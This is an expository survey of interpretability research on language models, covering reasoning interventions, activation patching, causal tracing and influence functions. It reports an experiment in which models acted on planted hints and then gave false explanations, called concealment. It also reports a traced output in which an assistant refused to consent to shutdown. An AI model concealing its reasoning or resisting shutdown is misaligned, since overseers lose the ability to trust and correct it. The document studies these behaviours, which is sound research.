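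It is less clear that the gain comes from removing irrelevant influences. The suppressed words included parts of the standard instructions, such as "sentences" and, for the larger Qwen model, "concise". Suppressing these could weaken an instruction to be brief and lead to fuller reasoning. Comparing response lengths would test this. Jiang and colleagues also told the model in their question that common words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler, and they did not try a neutral wording.

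The gain also came from suppressing words in the prompt, so it doesn't show that suppressing a pivot word inside the reasoning would help. A variant that suppressed words anywhere in the preceding text, including the model's own reasoning, raised Qwen-3.5-4B's GSM8K accuracy to only 75.4%.

### Inserting a thought

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) added text to the reasoning instead of removing it. They wrote 50 requests for lists that nearly always included one particular item. For example, over 99% of the lists of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century included Albert Einstein.

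They then placed a hint in the part of the output reserved for the model's reasoning and let the model continue from it. An extreme hint told the model to avoid Einstein because he was human and it hated humans. A plausible hint gave the reason that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Three models answered each request 100 times without a hint and 100 times with each kind of hint, for a total of 45,000 responses. The table shows how often the expected item still appeared:

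| Model | No hint (%) | Extreme hint (%) | Plausible hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

The hints lowered the rate by 56 to 93 percentage points. The request was identical in every condition, so the inserted text must have caused the change. But each hint was an order to leave something out, so the experiment shows that models act on orders in their own reasoning. It doesn't measure how much an ordinary sentence of reasoning affects an answer.

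The location of the text also seems to matter. In a case study with a hint about Abraham Lincoln, the model attributed the omission to the user when the hint was in the user's prompt, but treated the decision as its own when the hint was in the reasoning.

Hao and colleagues next asked why the item was missing. A reply counted as disclosure only if it restated the reason in the hint and presented it as the model's own. These are the disclosure rates:

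| Model | Extreme hint (%) | Plausible hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The models usually gave another explanation, such as wanting to include scientists from different fields. In one of the few disclosures, the model described an "emotionally charged instruction" in its private reasoning, so at least in that case the earlier reasoning was still in the context.

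The paper says both that Hao and colleagues asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing and that they asked it after all 30,000 responses with hints. The reported 100 follow-ups per request fit the second account. If that account is right, DeepSeek-R1 was often asked to explain why it had omitted an item that it had in fact listed, and disclosure could be as high as 63% among the 56.4% of its responses that followed a plausible hint. For extreme hints, the rate would rise only to about 7%, so the finding of low disclosure for those hints holds under either account.

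Hao and colleagues describe the false explanations as concealment. They found that Qwen3-8B's activations during the explanations correlated with a direction associated with sycophancy, by up to 0.56 for some items. This correlation does not show that the model was trying to hide the hint, because a habit of giving polite, conventional reasons could produce the same pattern. In either case, someone checking these models would learn more from their reasoning than from their later explanation of it.

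### Resampling from one sentence onward

An inserted thought may be unlike anything the model would write. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoided this by having the model write the replacement sentence. They kept the reasoning before the sentence being tested, then generated 100 continuations that began with that sentence and 100 that began with a replacement. They measured the sentence's importance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of final answers.

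The new sentence often means the same as the old one, so Bogdan and colleagues count only continuations in which the two are dissimilar. The invented results below show why this matters. The model has to choose between the answers 19 and 20.

| Continuations | Number | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence kept | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| New sentence with the same meaning | 60 | 48 | 12 |
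| New sentence with a different meaning | 40 | 12 | 28 |

Without the filter, 60% of the new continuations reach 19, and the importance is

0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.2) ≈ 0.10

With the filter, only 30% reach 19:

0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.2) ≈ 0.58

The first figure is low because the model usually wrote the same idea again. The second measures how much depends on the idea when the model does not repeat it, but it is based on only 40 continuations. If 95 of the 100 new sentences had meant the same as the original, it would have been based on only five.

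Bogdan and colleagues studied a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion weights on ten difficult maths problems, using one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that planned or reconsidered an earlier step had the highest importance, and calculations had less. When they instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, as Lanham and colleagues had done, calculations had the largest effect.

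One problem shows why the two methods give different results. The model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits with four binary digits each make 20, which is wrong because the first digit's binary form starts with a zero that doesn't count. In sentence 13 it planned to convert the number to decimal, which gives 419,430 and leads to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at sentence 13. Forcing an immediate answer did not show this rise, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

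A low score is again ambiguous, because resampling gives a sentence little importance if the model would have made the same decision three sentences later, even though this solution depended on that sentence. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully deal with such cases. They also measured direct effects by blocking all attention to a sentence while keeping the later text fixed. The two measures agreed weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, which rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because resampling also includes indirect effects.

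The method takes a lot of computation. Fully analyzing one 144-sentence solution to one problem, with 100 continuations for each sentence, takes about 14,400 continuations.

### Training on the tokens that matter

Fine-tuning on worked solutions normally gives every token equal weight, although many could change without affecting the result. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained only on the tokens that a counterfactual test identified as critical. They took correct solutions that a model had written, replaced one token at a time with the model's second and third choices, and had the model complete each altered solution. A token is *critical* if both replacements lead to a wrong answer. In their illustration, the answer stays correct when "determine" replaces "calculate", but replacing "consider" with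 "break" leads to an error.

Fewer than 12% of the tokens used for training were critical. Ruan and colleagues trained five models on GSM8K solutions and tested them on eleven sets of maths problems:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Critical tokens only (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 | 55.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 | 59.2 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1 | 63.5 | 2.4 |
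| LLaMA3.1-8B | 38.7 | 39.2 | 0.5 |
| OLMo2-7B | 39.7 | 42.3 | 2.6 |

Training on the same number of tokens, chosen by attention or by the model's uncertainty, gave smaller average gains and sometimes losses. This comparison is better evidence for the test than the one with ordinary fine-tuning, because training on fewer tokens could itself help. The test may still mislabel some tokens. When a model is almost certain of a word, its second and third choices may be so unsuitable that they make the solution fail, regardless of what the original word contributed.

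Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, used a similar idea in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its own solutions are right. They replaced a calculation or sentence with placeholder tokens, kept the rest of the reasoning fixed and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. Parts whose replacement caused a larger fall received more weight in training. Measuring each part takes one run of the model, without writing a new solution.

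With importance weights, three small models scored 0.8 to 1.1 points higher on GSM8K than with equal weights, but the difference at the end of training was statistically significant for only one of them. When Khandoga and colleagues reversed the weights, so that the least important parts counted most, every model scored lower than with equal weights, though Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.3 points. Random weights did about as well as equal weights or slightly worse. The order of these results supports the importance scores, though each condition had only three training runs.

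Khandoga and colleagues found that long chains of calculation were about 11 times as common among the most important parts of the reasoning as among the least important. Bogdan and colleagues had found plans more important, but their method lets the model rewrite later steps. Khandoga and colleagues keep the later steps, so a plan the model has already carried out adds little.

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, recommended the opposite for sensitive tokens. They kept a solution fixed and added a verdict to the prompt that called the solution either flawless or worthless. A token was sensitive if either verdict changed its log-probability a lot. The most sensitive tokens were mostly words such as "But", "Wait" and "Therefore", while the log-probabilities of numbers and mathematical signs barely changed. Giving the sensitive tokens slightly less credit raised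 the accuracy of two Qwen3 models on five sets of competition problems by 0.9 to 6.9 points over standard reinforcement learning.

The two results are compatible because Khandoga and colleagues change part of the reasoning and measure the effect on the answer, whereas He and colleagues change the prompt and measure the effect on the reasoning. Praise can strongly affect a word's probability even if the word has no effect on the answer. He and colleagues regard the sensitive words as easily replaceable, but they didn't test this by replacing them and completing the solutions. "Wait" often begins sentences in which a model reconsiders an earlier step, and such sentences were among the most important in Bogdan and colleagues' experiments. Giving the sensitive tokens slightly *more* credit also improved on standard training, so the gains alone don't show that these words matter less.

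## Changing the model's internal activations

Changing a prompt or a chain of thought shows which words an answer depends on, but not which parts of the model those words act through. If a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" and "The man said that" with "he", the noun affects the pronoun, but the effect could pass through ten components or thousands. Researchers with access to the weights can find out which components are involved by overwriting activations while keeping the prompt the same.

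An *attention head* moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and each layer has a dozen or more heads. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately. Both add their output to the *hidden state*, the list of numbers at each position that later layers take as input. Researchers loosely call any single number in these activations a *neuron*.

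### Direct and indirect effects

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from medical statistics. They treated an internal component as a mediator, just as work experience can mediate the effect of education on an applicant's quality. A change to the prompt then has an indirect effect on the output through the component and a direct effect that bypasses it.

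Write R(x, z) for the readout when the model reads prompt x while one component has the value it would take on prompt z. If x is the first prompt and x′ the second, then

- total effect = R(x′, x′) − R(x, x)
- indirect effect = R(x, x′) − R(x, x)
- direct effect = R(x′, x) − R(x, x)

The indirect effect changes only the component, and the direct effect changes everything except the component. Here is an invented example:

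| Prompt | Source of the component's value | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| First | First prompt | 0.2 |
| Second | Second prompt | 0.8 |
| First | Second prompt | 0.5 |
| Second | First prompt | 0.6 |

The total effect is 0.6, the indirect effect 0.3 and the direct effect 0.4. The indirect and direct effects add up to 0.7, which is 0.1 more than the total, because the component and the rest of the model partly duplicate each other. The component's effect therefore depends on the prompt. Giving it the second prompt's value raises the readout by 0.3 on the first prompt, but only by 0.2 (from 0.6 to 0.8) on the second. Switching to log-odds doesn't remove the interaction here, since the direct and indirect effects then add up to 3.18 and the total is 2.77.

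Vig and colleagues measured the ratio of two probabilities and reported proportional changes in it. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, a proportional change, or total effect, of about 93. They then patched attention heads in GPT-2 small on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, and found that patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them.

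Across five sizes of GPT-2, the sum of the heads' separate effects was within 0.7–11.3% of their joint effect. In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Some of this gap arises because the effect is measured using a ratio. Two neurons that each double a ratio have an effect of 1 each, but together they quadruple it, an effect of 3. If all the neurons' effects multiplied in this way, separate effects totalling 4.0 would give a joint effect of about 54 (e⁴ − 1), roughly half the measured value. Vig and colleagues report that their findings also held with other measures of bias, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

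### Patching one run into another

Researchers now usually call this kind of intervention *activation patching*. It takes three runs:

1. In the *clean run*, the model reads the original prompt, and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. In the *changed run*, the model reads an altered prompt, and the experimenter records the new readout.
3. In the *patched run*, the model reads the altered prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with the stored value from the clean run. The model computes everything downstream as usual.

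If the patch moves the readout back towards its clean value, the patched activation carries information that the altered prompt lacked. When the model answers correctly on the clean prompt but incorrectly on the altered one, a patch can restore the correct answer.

One can also patch in the other direction, from the changed run into the clean one, and the results can differ greatly. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Restoring one head's clean activation in the changed run brings the answer back, so each head looks decisive. Patching one head's activation from the changed run into the clean run leaves the answer the same, because the other head still produces it, so neither head seems to matter. This is the same redundancy as in the example of the two sentences that both date the bridge, and running the experiment in both directions helps to reveal it.

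### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching to look for where a model recalls a fact. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". For the changed run, they kept the words but added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle" to obscure the subject. They then restored one hidden state at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

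They ran this *causal tracing* on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) expresses such results as a share of the loss:

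recovery = 100 × (P restored − P corrupted) / (P clean − P corrupted)

Applying this to the two averages gives about 47%. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt. They supported this by editing the weights of one such MLP to change the model's output about a subject.

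*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing results barely predict where editing a fact works best, although they should if tracing shows where the model stores the fact. The paper used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly, and compared the tracing result for each fact at a layer with the success of an edit there. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits in this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

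Edits at every layer tested except the last had an average success score above 96%, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4–9, where the standard methods edit, yet those edits still worked. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited layer, which weakens the original argument. The same problem applies to MEMIT, the editing method whose side effects Ravfogel and colleagues measured by replay, because its developers used tracing to help choose which layers to edit.

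Tracing shows which activations carry the information when the model answers, whereas an edit only has to override that information somewhere on the way to the output. Hase and colleagues made editing more like tracing by starting from a noisy subject and trying to restore the correct answer. Tracing results were then related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better.

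### Searching for sets of components

Most tracing studies patch one component or one layer at a time, which misses effects that appear only when several change together. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, instead look for the set of components with the largest joint effect. Testing every set is impossible even in a small model, since there are about 10¹⁹ ways to choose 14 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. GPT-2 XL has 76,800 neurons to choose from.

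Their method replaces the choice between patching and not patching a component with a sliding scale. Each component i gets a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

(1 − mᵢ) × its ordinary output + mᵢ × its output on the altered prompt

At 0 the component is untouched, at 1 it is fully patched, and at 0.5 it is an even mixture. Because the readout now changes smoothly with every mᵢ, gradient descent can adjust all of them at once. It minimises

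1 / (1 + ℓ) + λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

where ℓ is the effect of the patch on the readout. The first term falls as the effect grows. The second penalizes patching many components. The third is largest when mᵢ is 0.5 and disappears at 0 and 1, so it pushes each component towards a clear yes or no. All the numbers start at 0.5, and the two penalties grow during the search. The search stops when few enough components remain above 0.5.

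Yan and colleagues compared this with three simpler methods. One takes the best of 1,000 random sets, one takes the components with the largest individual effects ("top-k"), and a greedy search adds the most useful component at each step. These are the results for GPT-2 medium on sentences that test for gender bias in pronouns:

| Method | Effect of patching 10% of heads | Effect of patching 40% of heads | Time (minutes) |
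|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.2 |
| Top-k | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.8 |
| Greedy search | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.3 |
| Gradient method | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.6 |

The gradient method came close to the greedy search and ran 229 times faster. Yan and colleagues write that it beat top-k for every model and every number of heads, but in their results for Llama-3.2-1B, patching the top-k 10% of heads had an effect of 0.450 on the same sentences, against 0.366 for the gradient method's choice. For neurons, top-k also did better in the smallest model when the limit was 2.5%.

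The effects for neurons are much larger and harder to interpret. On Vig and colleagues' sentences about professions, patching a set of at most 5% of GPT-2 medium's neurons raised the ratio between the two pronouns by a factor of about 68 million. Vig and colleagues found that changing the word itself, which is equivalent to patching every neuron, raised the ratio by a factor of only about 117. Yan and colleagues observe that roughly half of all components work against the effect, so a search for the maximum leaves them out. The resulting set shows how far mixing activations from two prompts can push the model, but it doesn't explain how the model gets from "nurse" to "she", because the model never activates these neurons without the opposing ones.

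### Attribution graphs

Neurons are often hard to interpret because a single neuron can respond to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) therefore traced effects through a *replacement model*. They trained a second network to imitate the original model's MLPs using many more units, called *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognizable meaning, such as Texas or capital cities.

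For a given prompt, the method holds the attention weights fixed at their values from the original run. It also adds correction terms for the replacement model's errors, so that the replacement's output matches the original's on that prompt. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a constant weight. An *attribution graph* draws the features as points and these effects as arrows, leaving out those that contribute little to the output.

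In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the answer differently from the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on the original. Suppressing the Texas features stopped it from answering "Austin", and replacing them with California features made it answer "Sacramento".

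The swap is good evidence that the model finds the state as a step towards finding the capital, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce "Sacramento". But the graphs treat the attention weights as fixed, so they can't explain why a head attended to one word and not another, and their correction terms have no interpretation. The interventions can also be far stronger than anything in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that some of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments multiply feature values by up to 15. A feature that changes the answer at that strength may contribute much less at its usual strength.

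### When other components compensate

Removing an important component sometimes has surprisingly little effect. Researchers have studied this most closely in GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, the *name movers*, help raise the logit of "Mary" above that of "John". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the difference between the two logits is normally 2.57 and that removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing those as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

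Gong and colleagues prove that a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component as long as the experimenter measures components one at a time in the intact model. Their remedy is to measure each head's effect twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them:

score of head u = (size of u's effect without the name movers) − (size of u's effect with them)

They tested whether the score ranks the eight known backups above the other 133 heads. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary ablation and 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. Because the backups are a small minority, some other heads still ranked among them near the top, and average precision was 0.557 (1 is perfect).

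As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage to the output. The probability fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage in general. The experimenter must already know the main components to use the method, but it also helped complete circuits in eight models other than GPT-2.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of the apparent compensation comes from components that were already opposing the removed one, rather than from backups switching on. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the right answer's lead, and a later component always subtracts half of whatever that head adds. Removing the head takes away 2.0 but also restores the 1.0 that the later component was subtracting, so the lead falls by only 1.0 even though the later component's behaviour hasn't changed.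 In mediation analysis, 2.0 is the head's direct effect and 1.0 is its total effect, which ablation measures correctly.

To test this, they asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues set them to a series of values. On their scale λ is +1 at the neuron's normal value, −1 at its value for the opposite statement and 0 halfway between. If a later component switches on when the signal disappears, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. If it always opposes the signal, its contribution should follow a straight line:

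contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is negative for a component that opposes them. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two intermediate values with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might also fit, but the results are evidence against a sudden switch. In the GPT-2 small name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the name movers.

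This account can explain why a backup component looks dormant. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the component contributes 0 in the intact model and 0.5 when the signal is removed. Gong and colleagues' measurements could therefore be right even if no component switches on.

Another result suggests that more than one process is involved. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads one after another from Pythia-410M, a small open model. The heads that normally suppress copied words gradually stopped doing so, and the backup heads contributed more. The researchers then left the ten heads in place and cut only their direct input to selected later heads. This alone stopped the suppression, but the backup heads hardly responded. The signal that triggers the backup heads must therefore reach them by some route other than this direct input.

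On either account, a small effect from ablating a component doesn't show that the component does little in the intact model. To find out, one has to measure its direct effect as well, or ablate it together with the components that compensate for its loss.

### Activations that never occur naturally

A patch can also put the model into a state that no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that this is common across many intervention methods. It can happen even if each patched value is ordinary on its own. Suppose one number in a hidden state encodes a city and another encodes its country, and the two always match in natural text. Patching only the city could produce Paris in Japan. This mismatch is harmless if later layers read only the city, but if they also use the country, the output may reflect a reaction to the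 mismatch that doesn't occur when the model processes ordinary text.

Ahmad and colleagues' scale shows how far common ablations can move a neuron from the midpoint between its values for a true statement and the matching false one. Suppose those values are 4 and 2. The midpoint is 3, so 4 corresponds to λ = +1 and 2 to λ = −1. Setting the neuron to zero, a standard way of removing it, corresponds to λ = −3. This replaces the signal for "true" with an exaggerated signal for "false" instead of erasing it. Replacing the neuron's value with its average over a dataset has a similar problem, because the average can fall at a different point on the scale for each statement.

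The obvious remedy is to stay within the range of values that occur naturally. Ahmad and colleagues claim their straight-line rule only between −1 and +1, because responses level off beyond −1. For the same reason, one can't estimate an intervention's effect at normal strength by scaling down the result of a very strong one. Patching in values from a real run keeps each value within its natural range but doesn't guarantee a natural combination, as Yan and colleagues' sets of neurons show. Causal tracing is open to the same objection because its changed run starts from a noisy version of the subject that corresponds to no actual word. Replacing the subject with another real one of the same length would avoid this.

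### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a successful intervention may not identify the components responsible for a behavior. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) re-examined a study that had made a model more truthful by adjusting the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best predicted whether an answer was true. The choice of heads initially seemed right because the same kind of adjustment worked significantly better on them than on 16 random heads.

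Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible adjustment for each set of heads instead of using a simple formula. Adjusting the chosen heads now worked about as well as retraining the attention layers of the entire model, but so did adjusting many of the random sets. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough to get this result alone, though none of the five had activations that predicted truth especially well. By this test, at least five different heads could each be identified as the location of truthfulness.

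Activation patching is less exposed to this problem than a trained adjustment. Training can install a new behaviour in a component that had no part in it before, whereas a patch only inserts values that the component took on another prompt. But patching doesn't give a unique answer either. On one set of sentences, Yan and colleagues' gradient method and the greedy search picked lists of heads in GPT-2 small with an overlap of 0.64 (shared heads divided by all the heads on either list). The gradient method and top-k overlapped by only 0.44. When each method chose 20% of the heads, the effects were nearly the same, at 0.115 for the gradient method, 0.116 for the greedy search and 0.111 for top-k.

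Different circuits need not contradict each other, since a model with backups has more than one way to produce the answer. But they show that we can't conclude a behaviour is located in a set of heads just because patching those heads changes it. Joshi and colleagues warn against this step from one mechanism to *the* mechanism. A claim about a particular set of heads needs a comparison with other sets of the same size, each given its best chance to produce the effect. Gong and colleagues' control comes close to this standard. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups.

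## Tracing an output back to training examples

Activation patching shows which parts of a trained model an answer depends on, but the weights in those parts were learned from training data. Tracing an answer back to that data means asking another counterfactual question: how would the answer differ if one example had been absent from training?

The direct way to measure a training example's effect on an output is to retrain the model without that example and compare the outputs. This method, called leave-one-out, takes a new training run for every example. The comparison is also noisy, because two runs on identical data give different models if they start from different random weights or read the data in a different order. One example's effect can easily be smaller than this variation, so each removal would need several runs.

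### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions, a shortcut from statistics, into machine learning. The method calculates how the trained model would respond to a very small change in one training example's weight, then extrapolates to estimate the effect of removing the example.

Write θ for the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the *loss* on example z, which measures how badly the model predicts it. For a language model, the loss on a text is usually its negative log-probability, often averaged over the tokens. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over all n examples. At that minimum, the examples' pulls on the parameters cancel out. Removing z upsets the balance, and the parameters move until the remaining examples balance again:

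change in parameters ≈ (1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) lists how fast the loss on z changes with each parameter. H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Where the data as a whole hold the parameters tightly in place, H is large and removing one example moves them little. To find the effect on an output, one multiplies by the gradient of the loss on that output, q:

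change in loss on q ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive result means that the model would predict q worse without z, so z helped to produce it.

The simplest model is a mean. Fitting θ to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(z − θ)² gives θ = 4. At this θ, the gradient for each value z is 4 − z, and the Hessian H is 1.

| Value removed | Gradient | Estimated change in the mean | Actual change |
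|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | −6 | −1.50 | −2.00 |

Every estimate is a quarter too small, because the formula divides by four values when only three remain. The estimates still rank the values correctly, and the error shrinks to 0.1% with 1,000 values. The error is larger for groups of values. For example, removing 1 and 2 together raises the mean by 2.5, but their separate estimates add up to only 1.25.

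Unlike the mean, which has a single best value, a neural network has many good settings, and its training usually stops before reaching a minimum. Koh and Liang checked the formula on a small image network, with 2,616 parameters, that had not converged. For the 100 most influential training images, the estimated and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. They retrained the network from its finished weights instead of from scratch, which keeps the new model close to the old one.

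### Scaling up to language models

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, so it is far too large to store or invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its matrix from two much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has 10¹² entries and the two small ones have 2 million between them. This let them apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest model in earlier applications had 300 million.

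Grosse and colleagues also replaced the Hessian with a related matrix that always has an inverse. As a result, the scores estimate how the finished model would shift if one example counted more, while the model stayed close to its present parameters and outputs. In their tests, EK-FAC estimated this shift about as well as a much slower method. They did not test it against retraining, which would have taken far too much compute.

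Grosse and colleagues traced one output in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top-ranked training texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the refusal but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top text was a passage of fiction in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. The researchers found this shift from shared words to shared themes in many of their examples, and concluded that such role-playing comes mainly from imitation.

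No single training text had much influence on an output. An influence of 1 means that adding a copy of the text would raise the log-probability of the whole output by 1. For eight outputs plotted for the largest model, no text reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12–52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. A text had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion.

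These examples are suggestive, but they depend on how Grosse and colleagues selected them. They searched only part of the training data and usually skipped texts whose influence came from just a few tokens, because those often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether the influence of such texts is real or an error of the method. Also, a larger, fine-tuned model wrote the refusal, so the scores describe how smaller pretrained models would come to produce its words.

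### TRAK and the retraining tests

One way to trace an output to training examples is to train thousands of models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear formula that predicts the output from the examples included, much as ContextCite does with the sentences of a prompt. Influence functions are designed to avoid this retraining. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) imitates the experiment with far fewer models. It approximates the network near its trained parameters by logistic regression, using each example's gradient, compressed by random projection, as the input. It then applies a known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression and averages the results over several trained models. The formula's denominator corrects the kind of error in the table above. For the mean, dividing −1.5 by 1 − ¼ gives exactly −2.

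One retraining test uses the linear datamodeling score, here the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data. TRAK could match the score of the approach that trains thousands of models, on an image task and a language task, with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation. Scores for individual examples are less reliable. On the image task, TRAK's scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with those fitted to the retrained models, compared with 0.03 for the older influence functions.

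The second test removes the top-ranked examples and retrains the model. Park and colleagues used a 300-million-parameter model that had learned facts from a set of short texts. Annotators had marked which texts state each fact. The researchers compared TRAK with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. The first column below measures how high the marked texts ranked. It is 1 if a marked text always ranks first and 0.5 if the highest-ranked marked text is always second. The second column gives the fall in accuracy on 50 questions after retraining.

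| Texts chosen by | Ranking of fact-stating texts | Fall in accuracy after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.42 | 34 |
| BM25 | 0.77 | 10 |
| Annotators | – | 12 |

Plain text similarity was much better than TRAK at finding texts that contain the answer, but much worse at finding texts the model needed to learn it. As with citations from a prompt, a source can support a statement without having caused it. Removing every text marked as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 12%. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may combine facts, working out the country of the largest pyramid from one text that places it in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt. It may also learn a pattern, such as how to form "Korean" from a text about Bulgaria and Bulgarians. The texts TRAK found might therefore affect many answers besides the 50 in the test, which is undesirable when searching for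 the source of one fact.

### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence scores did poorly in most of their settings. They blame the approximations and uncertain convergence in fine-tuning, but their more basic objection is that a change in parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting the data.

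The strongest result in favour comes from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). They fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, so that only changes to the data could change the model. Their method works backwards through every step of training to calculate the exact derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B on instructions and removed random sets of 1% of the examples. The predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

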